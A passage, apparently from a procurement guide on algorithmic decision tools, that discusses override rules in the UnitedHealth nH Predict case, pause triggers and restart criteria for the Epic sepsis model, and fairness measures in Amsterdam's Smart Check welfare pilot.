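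In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the evaluation, pay and discipline of its care coordinators, going back to November 2017. UnitedHealth must also hand over documents on the goals of nH Predict, on whether it was designed to supplant physicians, and on the work of the company's internal AI Review Board, but it does not have to hand over the source code. The order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That is consistent with the allegations, but UnitedHealth adopted naviHealth's whole service at that point, so other parts of the service could have caused the increase.

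The judge said that whether nH Predict decides coverage was a question for later in the case. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) sets a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask the court to let them represent a wider class, and gives an expected trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027. So far, the court has ruled on which claims may continue and which documents the parties must share, but not on whether UnitedHealth did what the plaintiffs allege.

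### What the specification has to fix

A buyer can rule out the arrangement alleged in this lawsuit before it signs a contract. The entries below are invented examples for two tools like these.

| Point to settle | Child-abuse hotline | Care after hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Who may override | Call worker | Care coordinator |
| Direction | Free to investigate; a supervisor must approve closing a top-band case | Free to extend care; only a physician may end it |
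| Reason | A code and one sentence | A code and one sentence; to end care, also the Medicare criterion that the patient no longer meets |
| Time and information | Call notes and full county records | Full chart and the treating doctor's opinion; 20 minutes set aside for each physician review |
| Protection | No target for agreeing with the score | No target for closeness to the forecast, in pay, appraisal or discipline |
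| Log | Score shown, model version, decision, names and times | The same, plus every change to a review date |
| Review of the pattern | An analyst outside the hotline, every month | A physician outside the claims department, every quarter |

It matters which decision requires the extra step, because people take the easier route more often. Both columns put that step before the decision the buyer fears more, whether that is closing a dangerous case or ending care too soon. On the Allegheny hotline, the supervisor's signature protects children whom staff might otherwise overlook, but it may also be one reason so many false mandatory labels still led to investigations.

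The *reason* should record whether the employee thinks the output is wrong or just not relevant to the decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that call workers may trust a score and still depart from it, for example because another worker has just investigated the family. Only overrides made because the output seems wrong are evidence against the tool. If the log doesn't separate the two kinds, a vendor can dismiss every override as local policy and a critic can count them all as errors.

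Promised review *time* is hard to check afterwards unless the log records when the employee opened the case and when the decision followed. In Michigan's fraud cases, timestamps seconds apart cast doubt on the claim that an examiner had decided. The buyer can also have employees decide one case in ten before the score appears, so that they remain able to work without the tool.

*Protection* from penalties is probably the easiest condition to overlook, because it concerns how managers treat their staff rather than what the software does. Staff can face pressure even without a formal target. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) found that organisational pressures and incentives affected how far child welfare call workers relied on the tool.

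To identify employees who override carelessly, managers can have a second employee decide a sample of the same cases without seeing the score or the first decision, then compare the results. This measures the first employee's judgement, unlike an agreement rate, which measures only how often the employee follows the tool.

The person who *reviews the pattern* should break the overrides down by direction, reason, employee and group of people affected. The Kentucky results would not be visible in any single judge's case. A sudden rise in overrides with the reason "output is wrong" may be the first sign of a technical fault. The specification should define when such a rise requires somebody to suspend the whole tool.

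### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, an American scholar of government algorithms, doubts that rules of this kind protect anyone. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect, since the evidence suggests they neither judge an algorithm's output reliably nor correct its errors. In his view, the policies therefore legitimise tools that an agency should not use. Because a person makes the final decision, the agency feels safe adopting a flawed tool, and both agency and vendor can blame that person when something goes wrong.

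Green would move the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and show with evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

The Allegheny results are the best reply to Green's first claim, because they come from trained staff making real decisions with faulty scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people can guard against such faults, and that full automation would have been riskier. But Green does not recommend full automation. His alternative to a badly supervised tool may be no tool, and a study of how well staff cope with wrong scores can't show that they needed scores. A buyer hoping to save on labour may also be tempted to give up the hotline's advantages of open records and experienced staff.

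Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, agree that oversight fails easily and that a poor design can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. But they see this as a reason to design oversight better. In their framework, one person corrects individual outputs as they appear, others look for trends over weeks and can have the system retrained, and a compliance officer enforces regulations and contracts. They would judge this oversight by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe.

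This partly answers Green. A call worker who sees one family at a time could not have known that a database query was returning zeros across the county, but someone comparing thousands of scores with the records could have. However, more layers also give an agency more people to point to, and Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet understand what makes oversight effective. Until they do, a buyer should follow Green on the burden of proof and not count an override right as a safeguard unless it has tested it.

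### Requirements that a buyer can test

Several legal regimes now require human oversight of some AI systems, but a legal duty doesn't give a buyer the wording for a contract. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues try to supply it in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*. Their taxonomy has five dimensions:

- *Transparency and explainability:* which outputs the system must explain, to whom and at what stage.
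- *Human oversight and control:* where a person must confirm an output, how staff can override or disable it, and where they send doubtful cases.
- *User competence and cognitive load:* the training staff need, and limits on how much the system may demand of them when time is short.
- *Accountability and traceability:* records of inputs, outputs, model versions and the people who acted on them.
- *Adaptivity and predictability:* who approves a model update, and how users learn that the system now behaves differently.

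For each dimension, the buyer turns a principle into a requirement and the requirement into a clause. For example, the principle of human agency becomes a requirement that staff can depart from any recommendation. The clause might then require the vendor to make every recommendation open to override, and to log both the recommendation and the final decision. Other clauses can award points for a clear interface when the buyer compares offers, or make acceptance depend on a trial with typical users. An override function can be unusable in practice because the interface is poor or staff have too little time.

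The taxonomy is conceptual, and testing it in practice is left to later work. It covers the system and the vendor contract but not an employer's targets for its own staff, a gap that the UnitedHealth case makes clear. A coordinator could have a well-designed override button, enough training and a complete log, and still lose her job for overriding the system. The buyer therefore has to restrict its own use of such targets in its specification.

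An acceptance trial can test whether staff override wrong scores, as well as whether the override button works. A county buying a hotline tool could take 200 closed cases, raise or lower the score in 50 of them, and ask its staff to decide all 200 under normal time limits. The specification might require staff to depart from at least 60 per cent of the altered scores and no more than 25 per cent of the correct ones. With 50 altered cases, the override rate for altered scores would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so 62 per cent would be a weak pass.

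The county should report scores that were too low separately from those that were too high, since the Allegheny workers handled the two so differently. It should also repeat the trial each year with recently hired staff. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that people may behave differently when no child is at risk, so the county would still have to recheck real decisions later. If staff fail the trial, the county can give them more time and better access to records, then run it again with new cases. If they still fail, the county should judge the tool by the harm its errors would do if nobody corrected them.

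## Pause triggers: the Epic sepsis model

An override corrects only one case, so when a tool goes wrong for many people at once, as the Allegheny score did when database queries returned zeros, somebody has to suspend it. Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, switched off alerts from a commercial sepsis prediction tool in April 2020, less than four weeks after admitting its first patient with COVID-19. Michigan's unemployment agency had taken 22 months to stop MiDAS from making fraud findings.

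### How the model scores patients

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Prompt antibiotics and fluids reduce deaths. The Epic Sepsis Model is part of the electronic record software that Epic Systems sells to more than half of American hospitals. Its first version, from 2018, is a logistic regression, a formula that gives each fact in the patient's record a fixed weight and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes.

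The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* quotes Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's committee on clinical AI. He said the model's score is the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis within six hours. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert for staff to consider sepsis. Michigan Medicine chose 6, and many others chose 5 or 6.

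Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh objected that such a model learns to predict sepsis that clinicians already recognise, at the time they recognise it. The date of treatment is therefore an unsafe proxy for the onset of illness.

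### The 2021 validation

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers excluded patients eligible for live alerts, since an alert can change what doctors do. They defined sepsis by clinical criteria close to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found it in 2,552 stays, or 7 per cent.

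The usual measure of such a model is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67 per cent) while raising alerts in 6,971 stays. Only 843 of those stays involved sepsis, so staff would have needed to assess about eight patients to find one case. The model flagged only 183 sepsis patients whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

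Singh criticized Epic for using a definition of sepsis that matters less to patients, not for a faulty analysis. Later work also found that the model performed poorly. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of the original model and reported an AUC of 0.65. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study in which the model did no better than chance when evaluated only on data from before patients received treatment or tests.

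### How Michigan Medicine switched off the alerts

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, from November 2019 to April 2020. Three weeks before their first COVID-19 cases, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after, they had 6,634 patients but 1,363 alerts a day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9 to 21 per cent.

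Hospitals cancelled planned operations, so the patients who remained were sicker on average. That can account for the higher share, but not for the additional 410 alerts a day. The new patients also differed from those in the model's training data. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call this dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it is used on. They say the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, and many alerts were spurious.

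Wong and colleagues counted alerts without checking their accuracy, and nobody seems to have measured how many were false. Some may have been right. In *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (2023), Shappell, Klompas and colleagues found that the virus itself had caused sepsis in 28 per cent of COVID-19 admissions at five Massachusetts hospitals. Still, hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, and even correct alerts are disruptive when staff have no time for them.

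Nurses were the first to notice the problem and reported that alerts had risen to levels that felt "untenable". The hospital's clinical AI committee had the authority to act on their reports. Neither account of the decision mentions a threshold set beforehand. The pause therefore depended on nurses complaining during a pandemic and on the committee listening to them, and a buyer can't count on both.

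### The revised model

These results apply to the first version of the model, which many hospitals still use. Epic released a second version in 2022, which uses a more flexible method and can be trained on each hospital's own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. These figures come from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), a study that tested the second version on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems, including Michigan Medicine. Michigan Medicine had resumed alerts from the first version at some point after the 2020 pause, and adopted the second in November 2024.

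The second version did better at every health system, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. An evaluation published in 2025, in the emergency department of one safety-net hospital, had found AUCs of 0.90 and 0.77 respectively. False alerts remain common. In the 2026 study, with each health system's threshold set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, between 13 and 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold needed ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so one hospital's threshold is of little use to another.

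Measured performance also depends on how researchers count predictions. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found an AUC of 0.86 at three Boston-area hospitals when they judged each stay by its highest score. When they judged every prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. They had not tuned the model to local records, which might have improved both figures. A buyer that wants to detect a decline in the tool's performance has to specify the counting method first, so that it doesn't mistake a change in method for a change in the tool.

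### Six kinds of trigger

| Trigger | What staff might see | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Change in inputs | A new laboratory test, record system or type of patient | Before it happens if planned, otherwise within days |
| Change in outputs | Many more or fewer alerts than usual | Days to weeks |
| Change in error rates | Fewer correct alerts, or more missed cases | Weeks for sepsis, years for some predictions |
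| Overrides or successful appeals | Staff dismiss more alerts, or more people win appeals | Days for overrides, months for appeals |
| Severe single event | One patient's score appears in another's record | Hours, if staff report it |
| Unannounced vendor update | The same test case receives a new score | The next day, with nightly tests |

*Inputs* give the earliest warning because they change before any prediction goes wrong. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, describes an intensive care model that suddenly deteriorated when the record software changed and stored identical measurements differently. It also cites a finding that for up to 86 per cent of laboratory tests, the time of the order gave a model more information than the result did. Moving routine blood tests to an earlier hour could therefore alter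 patients' scores even if no one was sicker. Most input changes are harmless, so an input trigger should usually start a check before it forces a pause.

Changes in *outputs* are easy to detect because the software already records every alert. *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* describes a vaccination reminder whose developers logged alerts daily and reviewed them weekly to catch such changes. However, the same alert count could result from a faulty model or a ward full of very ill people.

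*Error rates* are closer to what the buyer cares about, but they take longer to measure. Suppose 12 per cent of alerts are normally correct and the hospital wants to notice a fall to 8 per cent. It would need to check about 360 alerts to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the fall, if it accepts a 5 per cent risk of wrongly detecting one. At the rate in the 2021 validation, that is more than two weeks of alerts, and the hospital must then wait for each patient's outcome. It must also check patients without alerts to find missed cases. An alert may also lead a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that later count as evidence of sepsis, which makes the tool look more accurate than it is.

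Overrides can rise within days of a fault. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists software releases and changes in workflow or policy among the causes of malfunctioning alerts, which lead to overrides. Appeals are slower to rise, and the backlog in Michigan's unemployment system peaked 18 months after MiDAS started.

A *severe event* should be something a working tool never does, such as attaching a score to the wrong patient. One missed case of sepsis would be a poor trigger, because the first version missed two in three cases and the hospital would have paused it every day. For *vendor updates*, the hospital can keep 20 invented patient records in a test system and score them every night. If any score changes and nobody has announced an update, the named person pauses the tool until the vendor explains the change.

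### Setting a threshold from normal variation

The weekly counts that Wong and colleagues published for the 24 hospitals can show how to set an output trigger. In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 cases, the hospitals together averaged between 863 and 983 alerts a day. The mean of those weeks, m, is 921. Their standard deviation, s, which measures how far a typical week lies from the mean, is 42. A simple rule pauses the tool when a week's average exceeds

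m + ks

where the buyer chooses k. With k = 2 the threshold is 1,005 alerts a day, and with k = 3 it is 1,047.

In the first two weeks of the pandemic, the weekly alert averages were normal, at 921 and 911. The average rose to 1,042 in the third week, above the lower threshold but five alerts short of the higher one, and to 1,363 in the fourth. A weekly average is complete only when the week ends, so the lower threshold would have triggered a pause after three weeks and the higher one after four. Michigan Medicine, relying on its nurses, paused the alerts between those two dates.

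The lower threshold detects a rise in alerts sooner but produces more false alarms. The next table shows the average wait before detection, assuming that alerts in normal weeks follow a bell curve and that alerts then rise by a fixed amount and stay at the new level.

| Threshold | False alarms | Wait if alerts rise by 42 a day | By 84 a day | By 168 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,005 (k = 2) | One in 44 weeks | 6 weeks | 2 weeks | 1 week |
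| 1,047 (k = 3) | One in 14 years | 44 weeks | 6 weeks | 1 week |

The two thresholds detect a large jump almost equally fast, so the higher one is clearly better for that purpose because it gives fewer false alarms. However, it is nearly useless for detecting a small, lasting rise. The false-alarm figures are too low, because eight weeks of counts are too few to measure normal variation precisely. Allowing for that, the buyer should expect a false alarm in about one week in 20 at the lower threshold and one in 80 at the higher. A full year of counts would give better estimates and would include a flu season.

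A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is better at catching small changes. Each week, staff calculate how many standard deviations the count lies above the mean, subtract an allowance of 0.5, and add the result to a running total that can't fall below zero. They act when the total reaches 4. If alerts rise by 42 a day, the total grows by about 0.5 a week and reaches 4 in roughly eight weeks instead of 44. False alarms occur about once in six years. *Detecting change in comparison to peers in NHS prescribing data* adapted the method to English prescribing data because ordinary control charts miss small changes.

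The choice of measure can matter more than the choice of k. If the hospitals had tracked the share of patients with an alert, it would have passed its three-standard-deviation limit of 10.3 per cent by the end of the second week, when it reached 10.6. But the share had risen because healthier patients were leaving. The number of alerts that week was slightly below normal, so staff would have had no extra work. The hospitals would have had good reason to investigate the rise, but little reason to switch anything off.

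Thresholds of this kind are adequate only if the normal level is acceptable. A model that misses two-thirds of sepsis cases every week is stable, so it would not cross them. The buyer therefore also needs fixed limits, such as a pause if fewer than one alert in ten is correct, or if there are more alerts than nurses can properly assess in a shift. A sensible specification might require the analyst to investigate within one working day at k = 2, and the named person to pause the model at k = 3 or if any fixed limit is breached.

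### Who pauses, what takes over and when to restart

A committee may not meet until the following week, so one person on duty, such as the senior nurse in charge of the hospital, should have the power and the obligation to pause the tool at any hour. That person should have a named deputy. Finlayson and colleagues add that clinicians need an easy way to report concerns and should learn what happened to their reports. The specification can make such reports a trigger for a pause, which would put in writing what Michigan Medicine improvised. For example, the trigger could be senior nurses on three wards reporting within 48 hours that they cannot keep up with the alerts.

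The *fallback procedure* has to be ready before the pause. For sepsis, nurses could check every patient's temperature, pulse, breathing rate and latest white-cell count against a simple rule, as many hospitals did before they had predictive models. At five minutes per patient, twice a day, a hospital with 400 patients needs about 67 hours of nursing a day. Some hospitals may no longer have a fallback. Wong and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the ideal test would have run both versions silently, but this was not feasible because clinical care at the four systems depended on the alerts. A hospital can avoid losing its fallback by switching off the alerts on one ward for a day each quarter and practising the manual check.

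The hospital must also test any partial pause, such as muting further alerts for some hours after the first, as many hospitals do. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because early false alerts muted later ones that came closer to the onset of sepsis.

During a full pause, the software should keep calculating scores but hide them from staff. This *shadow run* tests the tool on real cases without its output affecting anyone, and it supplies the evidence for a restart. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) provide a good template in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, although they were deciding whether to introduce the model's second version, not whether to restart it after a pause. They ran it silently at nine hospitals for over five months, on 198,494 encounters. They checked its performance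 every week, found no drift, and repeated the analysis using only scores from before treatment began. Across three definitions of sepsis, its AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94.

A hospital in the middle of a pause can't wait five months. At the rate of sepsis in the 2021 validation, four weeks would provide about 225 cases, enough to estimate the share the tool catches to within roughly six percentage points. The specification might permit a restart if all of these conditions hold:

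- The analyst has identified the cause, and the vendor or the hospital has corrected it or shown that it has passed.
- In a four-week shadow run on current patients, the tool catches at least 60 per cent of sepsis cases before treatment begins, and at least 15 per cent of flagged patients have sepsis.
- The number of alerts stays within what staff can assess.
- The committee, including a nurse from an affected ward, signs the decision.

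The numbers are invented. Michigan's results for the second version would narrowly fail the second condition. A hospital that finds 13 per cent acceptable should say so before the pause. If the tool has not met the conditions within 90 days, the hospital should remove it, because otherwise a temporary pause can last for years while the hospital keeps paying for the tool.

### When a pause does harm

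Switching off a useful tool can also hurt patients. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19 per cent lower where emergency departments had introduced sepsis alerts. If 14 of every 100 patients died without alerts, about 11 would die with them. The studies covered various alert systems and showed an association, so the figure may not apply to Epic's model. Dutta and colleagues found only one study in which Epic's model possibly improved outcomes. That study compared deaths before and after the alerts began and identified sepsis from billing codes. Greater awareness of sepsis could have added milder cases and made survival look better.

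The 2021 validation allows a rough estimate of how pausing the first version would have affected patients and staff in normal times. The model flagged 183 patients whom doctors had not treated in time, or about four a week. A four-week pause would have withheld a potentially useful warning from about 16 patients and spared staff alerts on about 540 patients who did not have sepsis. The pause would not have harmed all 16, since some doctors would have ignored the alert and some patients would have recovered anyway. But 16 is too many to dismiss, so the fallback has to protect these patients.

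The threshold for a pause should be higher when the tool is better and the fallback is weaker. A hospital can also pause the tool in only some departments. In the evaluation by Dutta and colleagues, the second version's AUC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A hospital with too many alerts might therefore keep them in the emergency department and stop them elsewhere. The threshold should be low for a fraud tool like MiDAS, because an agency loses little by recovering a genuine overpayment a month later, while a wrongly accused claimant may lose a tax refund.

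After every pause, the hospital should compare how quickly staff treated sepsis during the pause with how quickly they treated it in the weeks before. If treatment was slower during the pause, the hospital should strengthen the fallback or raise the threshold. If treatment was just as fast, the hospital has reason to ask whether it needs the alerts.

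## Pilot-failure criteria: Amsterdam's Smart Check

Michigan Medicine paused its sepsis alerts after it had bought the tool and made it part of daily care. A pilot lets an organisation reject a tool earlier, if someone has decided beforehand which results count as failure. In 2023, the city of Amsterdam piloted Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city had built the model itself, tested it for bias, corrected it and consulted people on welfare. It ended the project after the pilot. However, it does not seem to have set a numerical standard for the model, and its own accounts differ on whether the model failed.

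### Aims without amounts

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators. The investigators may ask for bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit their home, which can delay the first payment. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports, citing figures from the city's welfare policy adviser, Harry Bodaar, that more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong.

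Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, hoping it would eventually replace the caseworker's first check. Dutch officials had good reason to be careful, because the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in child-care benefits and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. The scandal led the cabinet to resign in 2021.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes internal documents in which the city aimed to investigate fewer applicants, reject a higher share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and do better than its caseworkers. One document projected that the model would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that overpayments can lead to debt because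 recipients have to pay back any money they weren't entitled to.

These aims are clear enough to test, and the first two constrain each other. A model could easily reduce investigations by choosing applications at random, but then it would not find more errors per investigation. However, the aims don't specify how many fewer investigations would be enough, or how large a difference between groups would be too large.

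The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project. It also consulted the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others who represented people on welfare, but the council did not approve the project.

### How the model scored an application

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each piece of information, so staff can see what raised or lowered a score. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can reveal ethnic background. The model labelled applications scoring above 0.56 "investigation-worthy".

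The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled more than half of these cases investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The share of investigation-worthy cases was therefore probably far higher in the training data than among ordinary applicants. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation. It was a proxy for whether an application really contained a serious error, much as medical cost was a proxy in the American hospital algorithm.

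### Four ways to measure a wrongful flag

The city tested the model by comparing groups of applicants. The results below are for the first version, before any correction. A "sound" application is one that did not deserve investigation.

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Share of those flags that were wrong | 33.33% | 39.60% |
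| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Share of people with sound applications wrongly flagged | 43.88% | 25.86% |

Statisticians call equality on the first measure statistical parity. The other three measures are the false discovery rate, the false positive share and the false positive rate. Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of the four measures, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. A city that looked only at the false discovery rate would have concluded that the model was biased against Dutch people.

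Simple arithmetic connects the first three measures. If s is the share of a group that the model flags, and d is the share of those flags that are wrong, then the share of the whole group that the model wrongly flags is

w = s × d

The model wrongly flagged 0.5304 × 0.3333 = 0.1768 of non-Dutch applicants and 0.3458 × 0.3960 ≈ 0.137 of Dutch applicants. Its flags were more accurate for non-Dutch applicants, but it flagged them so much more often that a larger share of them were wrongly flagged.

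The fourth measure depends on how many applications were sound. Let p be the share of a group that deserved investigation, and f the share of the remaining people whom the model wrongly flagged. Then

w = f × (1 − p)

The published figures imply that p was about 60 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 47 per cent for Dutch applicants. If the city had reduced w for non-Dutch applicants to 13.70 per cent, the same as for Dutch applicants, f would still have been higher for non-Dutch applicants, at 34 per cent compared with 26 per cent, because a smaller share of their applications was sound. As long as p differs between the groups and the model makes some wrong flags, w and f cannot both be equal across the two groups.

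Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the trade-off when it writes that, if the true rates differ, reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. A model could in theory flag 40 per cent of each group and be wrong in 35 per cent of those flags, which would make the first three measures equal. The false positive rate would still differ, and the model would find 44 per cent of the non-Dutch applications that deserved investigation but 55 per cent of the Dutch ones. A city therefore has to choose which inequality it can accept.

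Amsterdam chose to equalise w, the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. Officials reasoned that unjustified investigations harm applicants, so they should fall evenly across groups. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured how efficiently the model predicted more than how it affected vulnerable groups. The choice is defensible, since w measures how much of each group is harmed and is easy to understand. But an applicant with a sound application would probably care more about f, their own risk of being wrongly flagged.

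Every measure except the share of each group flagged also depends on whether staff correctly judged which applications deserved investigation. If staff were too suspicious of non-Dutch applicants, part of the difference between 60 and 47 per cent comes from that bias, and equalising w or f would not remove it.

### The shadow run and the correction

The city first tried the model in a shadow run on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022, and staff re-examined those it flagged. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

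The city also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the model's bias, but their bias was smaller overall.

The developers then *reweighted* the training data, making some past cases count for more than others. Suppose a dataset has 100 Western applicants, of whom 40 deserved investigation, and 100 non-Western applicants, of whom 60 did. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups have a weighted total of 50 cases that deserved investigation. The developers would adjust the weights of the remaining applications in the opposite direction to keep each group's total at 100. This makes the model less likely to treat features that are common among non-Western applicants as signs of trouble.

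The difference between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared on the city's chosen measure. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. However, the difference in the false discovery rate grew, and so did the difference in the false positive rate between full-time parents and everyone else. The developers had tried to correct only biases involving nationality.

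Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, wrote to officials that reweighting could not guarantee fairness for people in several groups at once. A model might treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women. The city could also have drawn on its own earlier research. CBS's *Research into fair and explainable algorithms* describes a study that the researcher Goedhart completed at the City of Amsterdam in October 2020. She compared several fairness formulas and concluded that they "don't always deliver on their promises" and that much depends on the quality of the original data.

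Neither journalistic account mentions a second shadow run in which the corrected model scored new applications. Such a run would have been sensible because the developers had corrected a bias found in one set of data, and nobody could know whether the correction would work for other applicants. The model did not use nationality, so reweighting could only work through other features, such as addresses or earlier benefits, whose connection with nationality could change from year to year. A second shadow run might have revealed the problem without exposing anyone to an investigation.

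### The live pilot

The sources give different dates for the pilot. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a public list of government algorithms, gives April to July 2023, with an end date of September. Lighthouse Reports gives June to August, and the Pulitzer Center article reports that officials had planned to start in March. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications.

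This time a flag could have consequences. An enforcement employee checked whether each flagged application deserved investigation, a second employee investigated those that did, and a third made the final decision on the benefit. The first employee may therefore have dismissed some wrong flags before the applicants noticed anything.

The model did poorly on all the aims. It led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and about the same share of them were justified as under the caseworkers. Its bias ran in the opposite direction from the first model's. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were also more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a comparison the city had not made.

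The training data may explain the surplus of flags. The first model's figures for Dutch applicants imply that it found 44 per cent of the applications that deserved investigation and wrongly flagged 26 per cent of the others. If half of 1,000 applicants deserve investigation, these rates produce about 350 flags, of which 63 per cent are correct. If only 70 deserve it, the model still produces about 270 flags, of which 11 per cent are correct. The corrected model did better in the pilot, but the calculation shows why a threshold that suits the training data can flag far too many ordinary applicants.

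Lighthouse Reports concluded that the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain and may be partly due to chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, for example, the rate for women would have been about 22 per cent higher. But a difference at least that large would occur about one time in seven even if the model treated men and women alike. The real numbers may have been more or less conclusive, which is why a buyer should calculate beforehand how many cases the pilot needs.

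Privacy law prevented the city from sharing the underlying records with Lighthouse Reports, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and sent back totals. The tests did not exactly reproduce some of the city's earlier results, but the differences did not change the conclusions.

### Who decided that the pilot had failed

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the city council he had decided to stop the pilot. He later explained that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* also attributes the decision partly to political pressure, though it dates the project's final shelving to autumn 2024.

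The published accounts contain no numerical threshold for stopping. According to the Pulitzer Center article, the city monitored whether the model could judge applicants without bias and whether it detected problems better and more fairly than caseworkers. The only criterion in the register entry is whether the new way of working was better for residents, which the city would decide after the pilot. During development, the team knew the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias, but this condition did not specify how much bias was too much.

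The city's audit office raised the same question that autumn, advising the city executive to discuss with the council how certain the city should be that an algorithm is free of bias. The executive replied on 10 October in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023). It promised proposals in the first half of 2024, and also promised to clarify who must carry out which bias analysis, and when. The letter does not name Smart Check, but it suggests that the city had no general standard when the pilot took place.

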